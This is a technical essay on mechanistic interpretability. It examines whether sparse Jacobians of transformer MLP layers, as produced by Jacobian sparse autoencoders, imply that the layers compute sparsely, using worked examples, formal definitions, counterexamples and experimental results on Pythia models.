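# Does a sparse Jacobian show that a neural network layer computes sparsely?

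## Sparse computation, Jacobians and the step from one to the other

A layer of a neural network computes sparsely when each of its outputs depends on only a few of its inputs. This matters in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations, because such a layer is far easier to explain than one in which every input affects every output. In an ordinary language model almost every weight is non-zero, so researchers can't identify the dependences by looking at the weights. They have turned instead to the layer's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes as each input changes, which takes little compute to calculate. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained coordinate systems in which that table has few large entries. Whether such a table also shows sparse computation depends on what a Jacobian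 measures.

### The layer and its features

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that keep adding to them. Inside each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. The MLP is the component at issue here. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its standard form:

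$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The layer multiplies the input vector $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ and adds the constants $b_1$. It applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each resulting number separately, then multiplies by a second matrix $W_2$ and adds $b_2$. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons, and they usually far outnumber the entries in $x$. The original transformer used ReLU for $\sigma$; ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many recent models, including Llama 3, instead use gated variants, in which one function of the input multiplies another.

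Without $\sigma$, the layer would multiply its input by a single matrix and add a constant. The sparsity question would then be trivial, because an output coordinate would be independent of an input coordinate exactly when the corresponding matrix entry was zero. This would hold at every input and for changes of any size. Most of the difficulties below come from $\sigma$.

The individual entries of $x$ and $y$ make poor variables for an explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual account is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions, though Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large models. Interpretability researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a direction in the space of activation vectors, treated as one variable whose value is how strongly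 that direction is present.

The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$s = \phi(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} s + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder produces the feature values $s$, and the decoder uses them to rebuild an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector. The SAE is trained to rebuild the vector accurately with few active features. In the TopK version, the encoder limits the number of active features directly by keeping the $k$ largest values and setting the rest to zero. A typical SAE might turn 1,000 numbers into 32,000 feature values, of which 32 are non-zero for any one token.

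The number of features an output depends on is relative to the choice of features. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Features also don't have to come from an SAE. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for using the MLP's own neurons as practical units and for comparing new dictionary methods against them.

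Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the MLP's inputs and another on its outputs. Together with the MLP, the SAEs define a function from input features to output features, which decodes the input features into a vector, runs the MLP on it and encodes the result. This function can be drawn as a graph with an edge from each input feature to every output feature that depends on it. The layer computes sparsely if this graph has few edges.

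### Why few edges would help

Farnik and colleagues explain the appeal of sparse computation by comparing it to a Python function that takes five arguments and returns one value, which a person can reason about. A function that takes 32,000 arguments is nearly impossible to reason about, however clearly each argument is named. An SAE at best supplies clear names, so if every output feature still depends on thousands of input features, the researcher can read the variables but can't follow what the layer does with them. Farnik and colleagues conclude that finding sparse computation seems to be a prerequisite for interpretability.

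The number of edges is a good but imperfect proxy for how hard a computation is to understand. A function that averages 32,000 numbers can be described in a sentence, and a function of only five arguments can be hard to understand.

There is some evidence that it is a useful stand-in. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of comparable quality. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and the researchers could explain all of it. One neuron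 detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up on such models, found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

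In Gao and colleagues' models, an edge is a non-zero weight. A zero weight is enough to establish that a connection is absent for every possible input. A sparse Jacobian has to meet the same standard. However, these models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of leading systems.

This is why researchers look for sparse structure inside existing models. In an early attempt, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) used Jacobians over a whole dataset to find the directions in each layer that most affect the next, then rotated the layer's activations to line up with them. In two toy networks, the new coordinates interacted more sparsely than those of a standard alternative. In two small language models, however, the interactions stayed relatively dense and the features were no easier to interpret.

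SAEs trained one layer at a time don't solve the problem either. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out that a feature in one dictionary may split into several in the next or merge into another. The graph then has edges that reflect this mismatch rather than a real interaction in the model. Farnik and colleagues addressed this by training the two SAEs together, with a penalty on large Jacobian entries.

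### A Jacobian worked by hand

The Jacobian of a layer at an input $x$ is the matrix of partial derivatives

$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

with one row per output and one column per input. The entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes when input $j$ moves slightly and all other inputs stay put. For an MLP the chain rule gives

$$J(x) = W_2\, D(x)\, W_1$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of $\sigma$ at each neuron's current value. With ReLU the slope is 1 for a neuron above zero and 0 for a neuron below it. The weights are the same for all inputs, so the Jacobian changes from one input to another only through which neurons are on.

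A layer with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs is enough to show the consequences. Let the neurons be

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

and the outputs

$$y_1 = h_1 + 2h_2, \qquad y_2 = 3h_1 - h_2$$

Take the input $(3, 0)$. The values before the ReLU are 2 and −1, so the first neuron is on and the second is off. The outputs are 2 and 6. At the input $(0, 3)$ the neurons swap roles, and the outputs are 4 and −2. The two Jacobians are

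$$J(3,0) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(0,3) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Half the entries are zero in each case, but not the same half. A graph drawn from measurements at $(3, 0)$ alone would show both outputs depending only on $x_1$, and one drawn from measurements at $(0, 3)$ alone would show them depending only on $x_2$. Each output has one edge on average over these two points, but the formulas show that both outputs use both variables, and at $(3, 3)$, where both neurons are on, all four entries are non-zero. The average number of edges an output has at a point is therefore not the same as the number of variables it uses.

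The same calculation works between features. Farnik and colleagues multiply the MLP's Jacobian by the input SAE's decoder on one side and the output SAE's encoder on the other. They also define the function so that only active features can have non-zero derivatives. With $k = 32$ active features on each side, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries can be non-zero. If each SAE has 32,000 features, the full matrix has about a billion entries. Nearly all the zeros arise because the SAEs switch most features off, so those zeros are not evidence about the layer. Farnik and colleagues therefore measure sparsity as a share of the 1,024 entries.

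### From a slope to an effect

A derivative is a rate. To estimate what a particular change would do, one multiplies the derivative by the size of the change, and the product is a linearized attribution. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it next to the quantity it estimates. If $M$ is some score computed from the model's output, $a$ an internal activation and $\delta$ the change to it, then

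$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta \qquad \text{estimates} \qquad \Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

Researchers use the estimate because it takes less computation. Finding the true effect $\Delta$ requires a separate run of the network for each component changed. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the derivatives for all the components.

The toy layer shows how the estimate can fail. At $(3, 0)$, the derivative of $y_1$ with respect to $x_2$ is 0, so the attribution for raising $x_2$ from 0 to 3 is 0 × 3 = 0. But $y_1$ rises from 2 to 6, so the estimate misses this edge entirely. For lowering $x_1$ from 3 to 0, again starting at $(3, 0)$, the attribution is 1 × (−3) = −3. This overstates the strength of the edge, because $y_1$ falls only from 2 to 0. The first neuron switches off when $x_1$ reaches 1, and lowering $x_1$ further has no effect.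 For a small change, such as lowering $x_1$ from 3 to 2.5, the estimate is exact.

### What the converse would need

A derivative describes how a layer behaves near one input vector. The claim that an output is computed from a few inputs covers every input vector the layer may receive, and it covers realistic changes, such as removing a feature entirely. A sparse computation graph implies a sparse Jacobian, but a sparse Jacobian does not imply a sparse graph. If output $i$ never uses input $j$, changing $j$ never affects $i$, so $J_{ij}$ is zero at every input vector. The Jacobian is therefore useful for refuting claims of sparsity. If an output has hundreds of non-zero derivatives at even one input vector, a graph that gives it five edges must be wrong.

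A sparse Jacobian does not by itself imply a sparse computational graph, as the toy layer shows. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a large change to an input may alter an output that a small change does not. We can conclude that output $i$ does not depend on input $j$ only if the derivative is zero across the whole range of $j$, for every setting of the other inputs. Even that is enough only if the function has no jumps, and a TopK encoder has them, because a feature can enter the top $k$ abruptly, with a slope of zero just before.

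They reply empirically, reporting that the layer is close to linear between the features they learned. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so if they are right, inferring sparse computation from a sparse Jacobian takes little further argument, at least in the models they tested. Those models have at most 410 million parameters and no gated MLPs. The strength of the reply also depends on how they measured linearity and over which changes.

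Once the exact claim is fixed, researchers can test in stages whether a layer with a sparse Jacobian also computes sparsely. The easier checks are to measure the Jacobian, vary single features across their range, look for gates and saturated neurons that cause the zeros, and estimate the error of the linear prediction. The later, harder checks are to change several features together, bound an input's effect over a whole range, and finally build the sparse graph and run it in place of the layer.

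## Stating which claim of sparsity is being made

"This layer computes sparsely" can mean at least four things. A sparse Jacobian is direct evidence for the weakest, but without further assumptions it does not settle whether the strongest is true.

### Four claims

Take a single output of the layer and write it as a function $f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of the input features. Let $D$ be the set of inputs that the claim covers, and choose a threshold $\varepsilon \ge 0$. The local edges at an input $x$ are the input features whose slope exceeds the threshold:

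$$E(x) = \left\{\, j : \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) \right| > \varepsilon \right\}$$

The weakest claim is local sparsity at one input $x_0$. It requires only that $|E(x_0)| \le k$ for some small $k$, and one Jacobian is enough to establish it.

Local sparsity at every input requires $|E(x)| \le k$ for all $x$ in $D$, though the edges may differ from one input to the next. Published measurements usually support a weaker claim. Farnik and colleagues, for example, report the share of Jacobian entries above a threshold, averaged over 10 million tokens. An average of two edges per output could come from 32 edges on every sixteenth token and none on the rest.

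A sparse union graph is a stronger property. The union graph collects every edge that appears at any input, and the claim is that this collection is itself small:

$$\Big| \bigcup_{x \in D} E(x) \Big| \le k$$

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) use this definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, which is about recovering hidden sources from their mixtures. They count an entry as part of the Jacobian's structure if it is non-zero for at least one input.

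Global sparsity does not mention derivatives at all. It requires a set $S$ of at most $k$ inputs such that, for any $x$ and $x'$ in $D$,

$$x_S = x'_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

Here $x_S$ means the values of the inputs in $S$. Once those are fixed, the other inputs can change by any amount, alone or together, and the output stays the same.

The words "alone or together" are needed. For example, $f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ is 0 at $(0, 0)$. Raising either input to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both gives 0.5. Someone who tested the inputs one at a time from this starting point would conclude that neither matters. Single changes are enough only if one tries them from every starting point and $D$ is a box, meaning that each input ranges over its own interval regardless of the others. Any joint change can then be made one input at a time without leaving $D$.

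An experiment can test finite effects without using derivatives. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) selects a set of upstream components for each MLP neuron, replaces the direct contributions of all the others with their averages, and checks whether the neuron's activation is preserved. Because this is a finite change to many components at once, it bears on global sparsity more directly than a derivative does. However, it tests only one replacement value per component. The selected sets are sufficient but may not be the smallest possible, so their sizes are upper bounds on how many components the neuron needs under this test.

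### Which claims imply which

When $\varepsilon = 0$ and the derivatives exist, global sparsity implies a sparse union graph, because unused inputs have zero derivatives. A sparse union graph implies local sparsity at every input, because each local graph is part of the union. Local sparsity at every input implies local sparsity at any one input.

The converses of these implications do not hold in general. In the toy layer, for instance, $y_1$ has one local edge at $(3, 0)$ but two at $(3, 3)$.

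The edges can also change as the state changes. *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) examined simulated robot-control tasks, using the Jacobian of the next state with respect to the current state and action. In one task, a robotic finger spins an object. The Jacobian has many zeros while the object spins freely and few during the brief moments when the finger touches it. A graph drawn only from the free-spinning phase would omit the edges that represent the finger's effect on the object.

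The remaining step, from a sparse union graph to global sparsity, is the most important one for someone working from a Jacobian. It holds under conditions that we can state exactly.

### When a zero derivative is enough

The function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $C$ such that moving the input by any distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Cr$. This rules out jumps and infinitely steep slopes. An MLP with ReLU neurons is Lipschitz, and one with smooth or gated neurons is Lipschitz on any bounded box.

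If $f$ is Lipschitz on a box and its derivative with respect to $x_j$ is zero everywhere except on a set of zero volume, then $f$ does not depend on $x_j$ anywhere in the box.

To prove it, fix the other inputs at some setting $z$ and let $x_j$ run along its interval. This traces a line through the box. The points where the derivative is non-zero or undefined have zero total volume, so for almost every $z$ they take up zero length on the line (this is Fubini's theorem). A Lipschitz function of one variable equals the integral of its slope, so on such a line

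$$f(t', z) - f(t, z) = \int_t^{t'} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(u, z)\, du = 0$$

for any two values $t$ and $t'$ of $x_j$. The function is therefore constant along almost every line. Any line left over has lines of this kind arbitrarily close to it, and since $f$ is continuous, it must be constant there too.

The kinks of ReLU, where no derivative exists, are not a problem because they occupy zero volume. Continuity alone would not have been enough, since the Cantor function is continuous and has slope zero almost everywhere, yet rises from 0 to 1.

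Applying the result to each input outside the union graph in turn shows that a sparse union graph is equivalent to global sparsity when the layer is Lipschitz, the domain is a box, and $\varepsilon = 0$.

There is also a version for slopes that are small on average. It comes from global sensitivity analysis, a branch of engineering that looks for the inputs of a simulation that one can safely ignore. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, take inputs spread evenly over a box with sides of length 1. Let $\nu_j$ be the average squared slope in $x_j$ over this box, and let $V_j$ be the variance that $x_j$ still causes in the output when all other inputs are fixed, averaged over their settings. Then

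$$V_j \le \frac{\nu_j}{\pi^2}$$

For instance, if the root-mean-square slope is 0.1, $x_j$ contributes a standard deviation of at most about 0.03. Kucherenko and Iooss warn against inferring the reverse, because in highly non-linear models, ranking inputs by average squared slope can give a very different order from ranking them by contribution to the variance. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) points out that the bound also requires the inputs to be statistically independent. A language model's features are not independent, because they reflect words that tend to occur together.

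### Jumps, and data that do not fill a box

The zero-derivative result has two assumptions that matter in practice, and feature graphs built with SAEs can break both.

A function with a jump doesn't satisfy the Lipschitz condition. For example, a step function that goes from 0 to 1 at some threshold depends on its input, even though its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. JumpReLU, an activation function used in some SAEs, outputs zero up to a threshold and its input unchanged above it. If the threshold is 1, raising the input from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 1.1. The slope accounts for 0.1 of that increase, and the jump accounts for the other 1.

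With a TopK encoder, an output can depend on an input even when the union graph has no edge between them. Suppose two candidate features have values $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and the encoder keeps only the larger. The first output is then $x_1$ when $x_1 > x_2$ and zero otherwise. Its derivative in $x_2$ is zero almost everywhere, so the union graph has no edge from $x_2$ to the first output. But at $(0.6, 0.5)$, raising $x_2$ to 0.7 changes the first output from 0.6 to 0. Jacobian SAEs use TopK encoders, so they can have dependences of this kind that no number of Jacobians would reveal.

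When the data has gaps, a smooth function can depend on a variable even though its derivative in that variable is zero at every data point. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, construct an example on a U-shaped region of the plane. In one arm of the U the output is $((z_2 + 1)^2 + 1)/2$, and in the other it is $e^{z_2}$. The two formulas join smoothly where the regions meet. Neither contains $z_1$, so the derivative in $z_1$ is zero at every point. Yet at $z_2 = -\tfrac12$ the output is 0.625 in the arm where $z_1 = -\tfrac12$ and about 0.607 in the arm where $z_1 = \tfrac12$. The output therefore depends on $z_1$ as well as $z_2$, because $z_1$ determines which arm the point is in.

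The proof fails here because the straight line from one arm to the other leaves the region, so the slope is not defined along the whole line. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) gives a condition under which the proof works. Whenever two points in the data region share the values of the variables on which the output is supposed to depend, a path inside the region must connect them without changing those values. Integrating along that path again gives zero. A box always meets this condition, but the U does not, because fixing $z_2 = -\tfrac12$ leaves two disconnected pieces.

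The feature vectors that an SAE produces don't fill a box. If 32 of 32,000 features are active at a time, the vectors lie on a patchwork of 32-dimensional pieces, and most combinations of features never occur. A researcher can extend the claim to the full box and check derivatives at combinations that never occur in the model, or restrict the claim to real data and find another argument that zero slopes imply independence.

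### Small derivatives add up

So far, the missing edges had derivatives of exactly zero. Farnik and colleagues' method does not produce exact zeros among active features, so they count entries above a threshold such as 0.01. This weakens the guarantee from no effect to a limited effect. If the slope in one input stays at or below $\varepsilon$ in absolute value over a range of length $L$, and the output has no jumps, moving that input through the range changes the output by at most $\varepsilon L$. With a threshold of 0.01 and a range of length 5, the output changes by at most 0.05.

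This is a bound for one ignored edge. Let $S$ contain every input whose slope exceeds $\varepsilon$ anywhere in a box. If $x$ and $x'$ agree on $S$, a Lipschitz function satisfies

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon \sum_{j \notin S} |x_j - x'_j|$$

and the sum can be large. Take $f = 0.009\,(x_1 + \dots + x_{1000})$. At a threshold of 0.01 this function has no edges at all, at any input. Raise every input by 1 and the output rises by 9.

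That is the worst case, in which many inputs change together and all the small effects have the same sign. If the signs are mixed, most of the total cancels. In Farnik and colleagues' setup, only 32 input features are active on any token, so unit changes to all of them, through edges of slope 0.009, would move an output by at most about 0.29. A total like 9 is possible when thousands of variables can be active at once, as with neurons.

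Whether an edge passes the threshold also depends on how the features are scaled. If an input feature's values are multiplied by 100 and its decoder vector is divided by 100, the layer receives the same vector, but the derivative with respect to that feature is 100 times smaller. An edge of 0.5 becomes 0.005 and falls below a threshold of 0.01. Farnik and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every decoder vector to length 1 throughout training. For any other choice of features, a count of edges above a threshold means little unless the reader knows how the features are scaled. Adding up the absolute slopes of the ignored edges, as well as counting the ones kept, would show how much the count might leave out.

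### A selector with eleven inputs

Neither jumps nor thresholds play any part in the next example, which separates local sparsity at every input from a sparse union graph. A selector has three address bits $a = (a_1, a_2, a_3)$ and eight data values $d_{000}, \dots, d_{111}$ between 0 and 1. The address picks out one data value, which becomes the output. A ReLU layer with eight neurons, one for each address $c$, can do this:

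$$f(a, d) = \sum_{c} \text{ReLU}\big( d_c - 2\, m_c(a) \big), \qquad m_c(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} |a_i - c_i|$$

Here $m_c(a)$ is the number of bits in which $a$ differs from $c$. Each term $|a_i - c_i|$ equals $a_i$ when $c_i$ is 0 and $1 - a_i$ when $c_i$ is 1, so every neuron receives an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs.

If the address is 101 and $d_{101} = 0.7$, the neuron for 101 has no mismatched bits and outputs 0.7. Every other neuron has at least one mismatched bit, so its input is at most $1 - 2 = -1$ and it stays off. The output is 0.7, as it should be.

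The derivative with respect to $d_{101}$ is 1, and for the other seven data values it is 0. The address bits need one-sided derivatives, because a bit at 0 can only increase and a bit at 1 can only decrease. Moving any address bit by a small amount $t$ creates a mismatch of $t$ and lowers the output by $2t$, so each of these three derivatives has size 2. Four of the eleven derivatives are therefore non-zero, and the same is true at each of the eight addresses whenever the selected value is positive.

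The Jacobian is no denser when the address bits take fractional values. A neuron is on only if its mismatch is below one half. Two different addresses differ in at least one bit, so their mismatches add up to at least 1, and no two neurons can be on together. So at most four derivatives are non-zero wherever the derivatives exist.

Yet the output depends on all eleven inputs. Each data value is the output at its own address, and changing an address bit selects a different data value, which can change the output. The layer has local sparsity with $k = 4$ at every input vector, but its union graph includes all eleven inputs.

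The gap grows quickly with size. With 15 address bits there are 32,768 data values, about as many as the features of a typical SAE. At most 16 derivatives are non-zero at once, although all 32,783 inputs can affect the output. A researcher sampling text would find the edge from a data value only if its address appeared in the sample, so a union graph estimated from data can be missing edges until every address has appeared.

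### What is known for Boolean functions

For functions whose inputs and output are all bits, there is an exact theory of how many input bits can matter overall if only a few matter at a time. The sensitivity of such a function at an input is the number of single bit flips that change the output there. Its maximum over all inputs, $s$, corresponds to the $k$ in local sparsity at every input. A variable is relevant if flipping it changes the output for at least one input, so the relevant variables correspond to the union graph.

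Hans-Ulrich Simon proved in 1983 that the number of relevant variables is at most $s \cdot 4^s$. Wellens (2020) recounts this result in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, and Prūsis and Vihrovs (2024) restate the proof in *Boolean Functions with Minimal Spectral Sensitivity*.

Suppose variable $i$ is relevant. Then there is a pair of inputs that differ only in $i$ and have different outputs. Flip some other variable $j$ in both members of the pair. At each member, at most $s - 1$ variables besides $i$ can change the output, so all but at most $2(s - 1)$ choices of $j$ leave both outputs as they were. Each of these choices gives a new pair at which $i$ still matters, and one can repeat the step from there. A counting lemma then shows that $i$ must matter on at least a fraction $4^{-(s-1)}$ of all inputs. Added up over all the relevant variables, these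 fractions equal the average sensitivity, which can't exceed $s$. If there are $n$ relevant variables, then $n \cdot 4^{-(s-1)} \le s$, or

$$n \le s \cdot 4^{\,s-1}$$

which is slightly tighter than the form in which people usually quote the bound. A function with a million relevant variables must therefore have a sensitivity of at least 10.

The number of relevant variables can grow exponentially with sensitivity. If the selector's data values are bits, it has sensitivity 4 and 11 relevant variables. With $b$ address bits, it has sensitivity $b + 1$ and $b + 2^b$ relevant variables. Prūsis and Vihrovs describe a variant with the same number of variables but only about half the sensitivity, which is close to the minimum possible for that many variables. Wellens observes that in most known functions of this kind, almost all the variables are never sensitive at the same time, just as no two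 of the selector's data values are.

Two related results measure complexity by the degree $d$ of the polynomial that represents the function. Nisan and Szegedy showed in 1994 that the function has at most $d \cdot 2^{d-1}$ relevant variables, and Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018) improved this bound to $6.614 \cdot 2^d$ in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*. Huang (2019) proved in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* that the degree is at most $s^2$, where $s$ is the function's sensitivity.

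These theorems are only an analogy for a layer with real-valued features. They concern bit flips, which are finite changes, while a derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, so none of them limits how many features a layer with a sparse Jacobian can depend on overall. The analogy is also limited because bits have only two values. Valyuzhenich (2026), in *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables*, extends the degree bound to inputs with $q$ possible values, where the maximum number of relevant variables grows with $q$. Even at degree 2, this maximum is at least $q + 1$, because a single input with $q$ values can select among $q$ bits.

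With a continuous address the limit disappears. Let $t$ range from 1 to $N$, let the data values $d_1, \dots, d_N$ lie between 0 and 1, and define

$$f(t, d) = \sum_{c=1}^{N} \text{ReLU}\big( d_c - 2\,|t - c| \big)$$

This function is Lipschitz, and its inputs fill a box. Only the term whose $c$ is nearest to $t$ can be on, so at most two derivatives are non-zero at any input, one for $t$ and one for a single data value. The function still depends on all $N + 1$ inputs, and $N$ can be arbitrarily large.

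## Measuring local sparsity and moving one feature through its range

The selector shows that a layer can have a sparse Jacobian at every point and still use all its inputs. We need experiments to tell whether the MLPs in language models are like that. Farnik and colleagues trained SAEs that make an MLP's Jacobian sparse, then moved single features by realistic amounts to see whether the slopes predicted how the outputs changed.

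### Training two SAEs against the Jacobian

The experiments use Pythia, a family of open language models, at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The TopK SAEs on an MLP's inputs and outputs each normally keep $k = 32$ features per token. Each SAE's dictionary has 32 or 64 times as many features as the vector has entries. For Pythia-410m, each dictionary has 65,536 features.

With the MLP written as $f$, the function from input features to output features is

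$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k$$

Here $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ largest input feature values, $d_x$ is the input SAE's decoder, and $e_y$ is the output SAE's encoder, which has a TopK step of its own. Both SAEs train at once on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions. The third is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, divided by the largest possible number of non-zero entries. An L1 penalty pushes every entry towards zero equally hard, whatever its size, so it tends to remove small entries and leave a few large ones, whereas a squared penalty would push hardest on the large entries and leave many small ones. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and $\lambda = 0$ gives two ordinary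 SAEs. Farnik (2025), in *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the post announcing the work, reports that the team tried about a dozen penalties. One called SCAD, which stops growing once an entry is large, did slightly better than L1, but they kept L1 for simplicity.

In an early version, the MLP ran on the input SAE's reconstruction during training, so the output SAE's training data shifted whenever the input SAE changed, and training became unstable. Farnik and colleagues therefore feed the MLP the model's real activations, and the output SAE learns from real MLP outputs. But $f_s$ still starts from the decoded vector $\hat{x}$, so its derivatives describe the MLP near that reconstruction, which is close but not identical to the model's real activation vector.

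### From a trillion entries to 1,024

At about a billion entries per token, the full Jacobians for a batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion. A short formula gives the 1,024 per token that can be non-zero:

$$J^{\text{active}} = \big(W_y^{\text{enc}} W_2\big)\; D \;\big(W_1 W_x^{\text{dec}}\big)$$

$W_x^{\text{dec}}$ contains only the decoder vectors of the 32 active input features, and $W_y^{\text{enc}}$ contains only the encoder rows of the 32 active output features. The right-hand bracket gives the rate at which each input feature changes each neuron. As before, the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the slope of each neuron's activation function, which in Pythia is GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The left-hand bracket gives the rate at which each neuron changes each output feature.

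The calculation takes three matrix products, one for each bracket and one to join them, because multiplying by $D$ only rescales rows. On Pythia-70m, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes on a single graphics card, and training one ordinary SAE took 33 minutes. Two ordinary SAEs would have taken 66 minutes, so the penalty added about 9% to the training time.

The saving depends on the entries for inactive features being zero by construction. For inactive inputs, $\tau_k$ makes these entries zero without changing the function's value, because the input SAE's output already has at most $k$ active features. Without $\tau_k$, those derivatives could be nonzero, since raising an inactive feature changes the decoded vector just as raising an active one does. Farnik and colleagues exclude these changes because a vector with more than $k$ active features could not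 have come from the SAE.

That reason applies to switching on a 33rd feature, but not to exchanging one feature for another, which happens constantly between tokens. Suppose $k = 1$, the input features are $s = (2, 0)$, and the rest of the function computes $s_1 + 3s_2$. The Jacobian entry for $s_2$ is zero at this token, but it is 3 on a token where $s_2$ is active instead. Collecting entries over many tokens recovers this edge, but the Jacobian at the first token does not show how swapping $s_1$ for $s_2$ there would change the output. A low count of edges per token therefore describes only the features already active on that token.

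### How sparse the Jacobians are

Farnik and colleagues found that the share of active entries above a small threshold, averaged over 10 million tokens at layer 15 of Pythia-410m, is far lower for Jacobian SAEs than for ordinary SAEs. They found the same pattern at layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 7 of Pythia-160m.

A larger $\lambda$ makes the Jacobian sparser but the SAEs' reconstructions less faithful. To measure this loss, they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and recorded how much worse the model predicted text, relative to the damage from setting the activations to zero. Small values of $\lambda$ give results close to those of ordinary SAEs, while above about 1, every quality measure gets worse. In between, they found settings where the Jacobian is much sparser and the model's predictions are only slightly worse, at about $\lambda = 0.5$ for Pythia-410m and $\lambda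 = 1$ for Pythia-70m. Automated interpretability ratings of individual features were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

Almost all the damage from a large $\lambda$ occurs in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues do not explain why. The formula suggests a possible reason. It uses the input SAE's decoder vectors, whose length stays at 1 throughout training, and the output SAE's encoder rows, whose length can change. Training can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking those rows, which weakens every output feature's response to all inputs and makes the output harder to reconstruct. If this happens, part of the fall in the Jacobian's entries comes from weaker responses rather than fewer edges.

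The strongest edges mostly link features with related meanings. For example, one input feature and one output feature in Pythia-410m are both active on the tokens just before *'t* in words such as *didn't* and *couldn't*, and the Jacobian entry between them reaches 0.40. Another strong edge, with entries of up to 0.33, joins two features that respond to *there*. In the example where this entry is largest, the input feature's activation never exceeds 0.57, so by the linear estimate removing it would change the output feature by at most about 0.19. The output feature reaches 4.7 in the same example, so an input can have one of the largest slopes in the layer and still supply only a small part of the output.

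As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the measurement on networks whose weights they had randomized. Trained networks had substantially sparser Jacobians than random ones for both kinds of SAE, and the penalty produced a larger relative improvement in the trained networks. The researchers take this as evidence that the sparsity reflects structure the model learned.

### Shrinking a function looks like sparsifying it

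A reader of Farnik's post objected to the comparison with random networks. Suppose training only multiplied the MLP's output by a small constant $c$. Every Jacobian entry would shrink by the same factor, so fewer entries would pass the threshold and the Jacobian would appear sparser, even though each output would depend on the same inputs as before.

The paper has a reply to a related worry, that the penalty makes Jacobians smaller without making them sparser. It uses $L_p$ norms, which treat the Jacobian as one long list of numbers and measure its overall size:

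$$\|J\|_p = \Big( \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is small, many small entries can contribute a lot to the $L_p$ norm. As $p$ grows, the largest entries dominate, and $L_\infty$ is the largest absolute value. For example, if a list contains 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, halving every entry halves every norm. Reducing only the three small entries to 0.01 lowers $L_1$ from 0.70 to 0.43 and $L_2$ from 0.44 to 0.40, but $L_4$ barely changes and $L_\infty$ stays at 0.4. Farnik and colleagues found mostly the second pattern at layer 4 of Pythia-70m, averaged over a million tokens. The Jacobians became slightly smaller, but the main change was that the low-$p$ norms fell while the high-$p$ norms stayed roughly level.

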